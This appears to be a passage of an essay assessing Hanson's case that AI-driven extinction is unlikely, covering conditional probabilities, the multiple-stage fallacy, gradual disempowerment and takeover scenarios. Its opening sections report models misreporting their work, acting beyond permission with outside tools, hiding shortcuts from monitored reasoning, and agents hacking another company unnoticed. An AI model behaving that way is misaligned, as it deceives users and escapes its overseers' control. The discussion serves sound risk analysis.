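Tests have also stopped a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking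 permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI was giving up something valuable.

This is much what Hanson said owners would do. The faults show that a more capable version can behave worse than the one before, but not that the model had goals of its own, since it could have overstepped while trying to do what the user asked. Earlier that month, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and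 what comes next*, objected that tests on mundane tasks can't support broad claims about alignment. The objection matters more for good results than for bad ones, because a model that misleads users in everyday work clearly has a fault, while one that doesn't may not have met the situation in which it would.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a less comforting case at Google. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good grade without doing the task as intended. The model writes its reasoning before it answers, and developers read it for signs of trouble.

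Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During the run, features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, while words referring to shortcuts became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving when it was getting worse.

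It was a small run, separate from any production model, and a shortcut on a graded task is far from a plan against humanity. Google also found the problem and published it. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. Still, the run is a partial answer to Hanson's question about the early stage. The model did not have to be superintelligent, or even intend to conceal anything, for an ordinary training mistake to make its developers lose sight of part of what it was doing.

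Cheng gives another example of how far measurement can lag behind training. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model can. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for this ability did not yet exist. The commenter had made a similar point in 2023 about developers not knowing what they had trained.

OpenAI also failed to notice something more serious. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company seemed unaware for months of what some of its agents were doing before they hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and that it had closely monitored only its highest-risk work. Once it knew, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, expanded its monitoring and raised its standards for alignment, according to its *Path to Astra*. It held back certain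 larger training runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August.

Hanson had found it hard to believe that owners would be so oblivious, but these owners apparently were for months. He was right that they would act when they found out. Acting late was good enough in this case because people could still stop the agents. If a system had been improving as quickly as foom requires, the same delay could have left no time to stop it.

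## Do the probabilities multiply, and is the whole chain needed?

To get the probability of the whole extinction story, we multiply the probabilities of its steps, taking each step's probability in a world where the earlier steps have already happened. For three events the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

For the seventh assumption, for instance, we need the chance that owners would miss what was happening, given that an AI had already found an extremely powerful way to improve itself and the other assumptions had come true. How often firms miss faults in ordinary products is only a rough guide to that chance.

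The following numbers are illustrations, not Hanson's. If each of the seven steps has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all seven is 0.8%. If the first step has a 50% chance but makes each of the other six 90% likely, the total is about 27%. A total of 1% requires each step to have a chance of about 52%, and a total of 0.1% requires about 37% per step. So Hanson can reach a very low figure without any single assumption being very unlikely. His figure is also sensitive to changes in the estimates for individual steps. Raising one step from 50% to 90% nearly doubles the total, and doing this for four steps multiplies it by about ten.

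### Which assumptions depend on each other

Shapira paraphrased Hanson's case as seven independent assumptions at about 50% each. Hanson gave no such numbers in their 2024 debate. In the excerpts Shapira published from his podcast, Doom Debates, Hanson only called the AI doom story a set of elements that are each "kind of unlikely". Shapira objected that anyone can make a position look improbable by splitting it into parts this way. Hanson answered that Shapira would have to name an underlying event that would make all the elements happen together.

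Speed is the best candidate for a factor that makes several assumptions more likely at once. If one AI's abilities multiplied within weeks, rivals would have little time to copy its method (assumption 4) and its owners would have little time to notice (assumption 7). Hanson partly grants this on Bankless. If all seven assumptions start at 50% and a fast method raises those two to 90%, the probability of the whole chain rises from 0.8% to about 2.5%. That is about three times as high but still small, because speed does little to make the system an agent or change its goals.

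The assumptions about size, breadth and persistence (1 to 3) probably go together as well. Hanson rightly argues in Quillette that a technology with several rare properties must be rarer still, but how much rarer depends on how often those properties occur together. The three exceptions he allows, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, were all large, broad and long-lasting. Anyone who accepts a single very large advance in problem-solving ability should therefore think breadth and persistence fairly likely too. Farming and industry were not secret, however, since both spread widely.

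Some dependencies between the assumptions support Hanson's argument. On Bankless he says that a few owners might build an agent on purpose, but they would know it was unusual and monitor it more closely. Owners would then be less likely to miss a problem with an agent, though this matters less now that agents are ordinary products. He also points out that the system starts as one AI among many of similar ability. Owners who saw a problem early could use thousands of other AIs against it. That defence works only while the gap in ability is small, so it also depends on how fast the system grows.

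Shapira argues that supposing an AI has improved by orders of magnitude and has goals that conflict with ours already mostly assumes that monitoring failed. This is right, but partly by definition, because if somebody had stopped the intelligence explosion early, the AI would not have improved that much. If later steps follow almost automatically from an early one, more of the chain's overall improbability must come from the early step.

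### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* named the general mistake in March 2016, years before Hanson drew up his list. It criticised a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who had written in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

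Yudkowsky grants that a low figure might have been reasonable at the start. He thinks Silver's mistake was to keep the last stages at 50% even if Trump had already won the first four. A candidate who has done that is probably much stronger than the forecaster supposed. Yudkowsky adds that people find it hard to revise their estimates enough when they only imagine such a surprise.

He describes two further errors. People overlook other ways to reach the same outcome, and they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look impossible. Trump was also able to skip one of the stages in Silver's forecast. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight Silver had expected in the sixth never took place.

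Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter thought that even careful conditioning might fail here. Kaufman's numbers gave about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a big and successful industry, that also made somebody likelier to develop the technology for revival. With some thirty probabilities to estimate, a forecaster will easily miss explanations like that.

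The complaint about middling probabilities mostly doesn't apply to Hanson, because he gives one total and defends it by precedent. The complaint about conditioning applies better. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or radically disempower humanity, and recommended taking the outside view on each stage. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that splitting an event into stages already commits the forecaster to imagining particular worlds, and that general base rates are a poor guide inside them. Hanson's evidence on secrecy has the same problem, because it comes from technologies that took years to spread and mature, while his fourth assumption is about a method that might need to stay secret for only a few weeks.

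Harms also shows how easily the same trick can make doom look likely. Suppose humanity must survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and a 99% chance of surviving any one year seems a modest guess. The chance of disaster over the century is then 63%.

No single project has ever outgrown the world and exterminated everybody, but that precedent doesn't settle the number either, because the estimate depends on how many opportunities we count. The rate is tiny if we count every new technology. If we count only the three great changes in growth, none of which was won by one project, a standard rule of thumb (Laplace's rule of succession) gives the next one a one-in-five chance of being different. Neither way of counting is obviously right, but Hanson's figure is hard to defend without counting every new technology.

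Hanson is still right that a scenario can't be more probable than any one of the things it requires. Bentham's Bulldog says that he did condition each stage on the earlier ones, and that people also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which they forget this limit. Yudkowsky calls multiplying by stages "a doomed methodology" in a passage that Arbital quotes, but the limit holds whether or not anyone multiplies. Someone who gives a local foom a 5% chance can't give extinction by local foom more than 5%, however certain they are that AIs will be misaligned. To believe in a much higher risk, they must either think a local foom is likely or think that disaster could happen without one.

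### Disaster without foom

The total risk is the sum over all routes to disaster, so an estimate for one route is only a minimum. Harms lists several that the five-stage estimate leaves out. People might use an obedient AI to do something terrible. One rogue AI might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everyone, without having to outgrow the world economy first. Or people might gradually lose their influence. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses how adding up routes can exaggerate the risk. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total of about 10%, but someone who overestimates each at 4% will get about a third.

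Hanson also discusses a violent seizure of power by many AIs together. This scenario requires neither a secret method nor a single winner, so it avoids assumptions 1 to 4. But the AIs would still have to act on their own goals, and enough of them, perhaps with human allies, would have to cooperate against everyone else. On Bankless, Hanson said that a war between humans and robots was "far more likely" than one AI taking over. But he thought future conflicts might equally well divide old from young, or one alliance of humans and AIs from another, because political coalitions are unstable and new ones can always form. One host thought that a new species competing for the same resources would make an unusually easy dividing line.

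In Quillette, Hanson distinguishes a mild revolution, in which AIs take only their own freedom, from one in which they take everything else too. He thinks humans would lose little in the mild kind, because AIs would be so easy to copy that competition would hold their wages near subsistence, and owning them would not be worth much. He advises against enslaving any AI that might resent it. He expects the worse kind to be rare because law and fear of retaliation would deter it. Working adults today could kill all the retirees and take their savings, but whoever joined in would have to wonder who would be next. AIs that relied on property law to keep the peace with one another would have the same reason to leave humans alone.

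The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in January 2024, in an essay from a series on otherness and control, that Hanson is too quick to assume that legal and social incentives will still protect humans once AIs hold most of the "hard power". Carlsmith doesn't argue the point at length, but one weakness in the comparison with retirees is that workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, while AIs would never become human. AIs could perhaps agree to take property from humans alone without making one another feel unsafe.

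A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by saying that clever people could in principle combine to defeat everyone else, but don't, because they have different interests and don't see themselves as one group. Another reader answered that this is reassuring only if many AIs are reliably on our side. If they are not, a world of quarrelling AIs might be as bad for humans as a united one. In the debate with Shapira, Hanson proposed as a remedy that humans and AIs share the same legal, financial and political systems, so that AIs have closer ties to us when they become more powerful. Shapira cited his grandfather's family, Jews in Poland, as a case where the law stopped protecting a weaker group. Hanson agreed that sudden changes in the law were something to watch for.

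Gradual loss of human influence is the route to doom that needs the fewest of the seven assumptions. Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed this idea in 2025 as "gradual disempowerment". Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If AIs do more and more of the work, governments and companies will have less reason to serve people, and voting and spending may no longer get people what they want. No AI has to escape from its owners, and everybody might see it happening. Competition could make the process hard to stop, because a firm or country that kept humans in charge would fall behind.

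Hanson thinks something like this is plausible. In Quillette, he says AIs might slowly become wealthier than humans if they were more patient, more productive or better protected from theft, and that humans might then stop running civilisation even if they could live comfortably. He says many critics find this outcome unacceptable, but he doesn't count it as a catastrophe himself.

### What counts as doom

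Hanson gave his reasons in a spring 2023 post on Overcoming Bias. Human culture is very flexible and has changed enormously over the last hundred thousand years, and he expects the pace of technical and economic change to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Together, these suggest that our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, whether or not they are AIs. If a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years do now, people alive today could come into conflict with descendants more powerful than they are.

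On Bankless, Hanson added that we have already rejected much of what our ancestors cared about most, including their religions and their loyalty to clan. He compared the future he expects with Yudkowsky's on how fast the change comes, whether there is one successor or billions, how different their values are, and whether they respect property. In his version, AIs displace us by beating us "fair and square" at the contests we already hold with one another, and we retire on our savings. He admits that this peaceful retirement is far from guaranteed. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post pointed out that Hanson's list of differences omits an important one, that all humans die in the foom story.

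Carlsmith takes the argument about descendants more seriously than the one about law, but thinks that if future people's values would horrify us even after careful reflection, that seems like a reason to try harder to influence them, which Hanson wouldn't want to conclude. Hanson might reply that we're glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad to have the values they ended up with, so we should ask whether the Greeks would be glad. Perhaps we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, in which case he would have been mistaken, by his own standards, to prevent its abolition. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning did much to change values. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling what later generations will care about.

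Two people could agree about what will happen and still give different probabilities of doom. Someone who counts a peaceful world run by AIs with strange values as doom will give a much higher number than Hanson, who sees such a world as an extreme case of the change in values that has always happened between generations. This difference in definition doesn't explain a disagreement about whether humans will be killed.

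### What the 2024 debate settled

Shapira wanted the debate to be a sequel to Hanson's 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, because he thought Yudkowsky had given up debating Hanson. Shapira put the probability of doom at about 50% and Hanson put it below 1%, so Shapira looked for their cruxes, the beliefs that would change a person's conclusion if they changed. He found two, according to his write-up of the Doom Debates episode.

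One disagreement was whether a single mind can become vastly better than humans at achieving goals in general. Shapira thinks it can, and points out that the human brain kept growing until childbirth limited it, which suggests that a larger one would have been better still. Hanson replied that human brains had been large for half a million years, and again credited culture. He also said that the spread of innovations usually matters more for growth than their invention. Shapira later argued that Hanson's own account of growth would therefore predict an explosion inside one giant AI, where an idea could spread from one part to another in under a millisecond. This is a good reply, but it assumes that one system already contains most of the useful knowledge, and anything that needs testing in the physical world would still take time.

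The other crux was whether economic data would give enough warning. Hanson said he would start to worry if job automation, or the revenue of the companies supplying it, rose well above trend. He expected an acceleration to take perhaps five years. Shapira compared this to tigers watching the Industrial Revolution. They would have had decades to react, but needed hundreds of thousands of years to adapt genetically. Hanson answered that tigers had no institutions for monitoring threats and coordinating a response.

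Humans can react faster than tigers evolve, but job figures are a poor warning sign for this danger. A company could use its best system for its own research long before selling it to anyone who might replace workers with it.

Hanson conceded that there was a lot of uncertainty, but said Shapira still had to explain how that justified a 50% chance of everyone dying within a generation. Shapira said his view didn't depend on a sudden explosion. He thought even years or decades would be fast enough if people could neither align the AIs nor keep up with them. That is a broader event than the local foom Hanson had been calling improbable since 2008. At the end, Hanson said he still wasn't clear which scenario worried Shapira most, that it wasn't the one he had expected, and that Shapira should write it down in a short essay.
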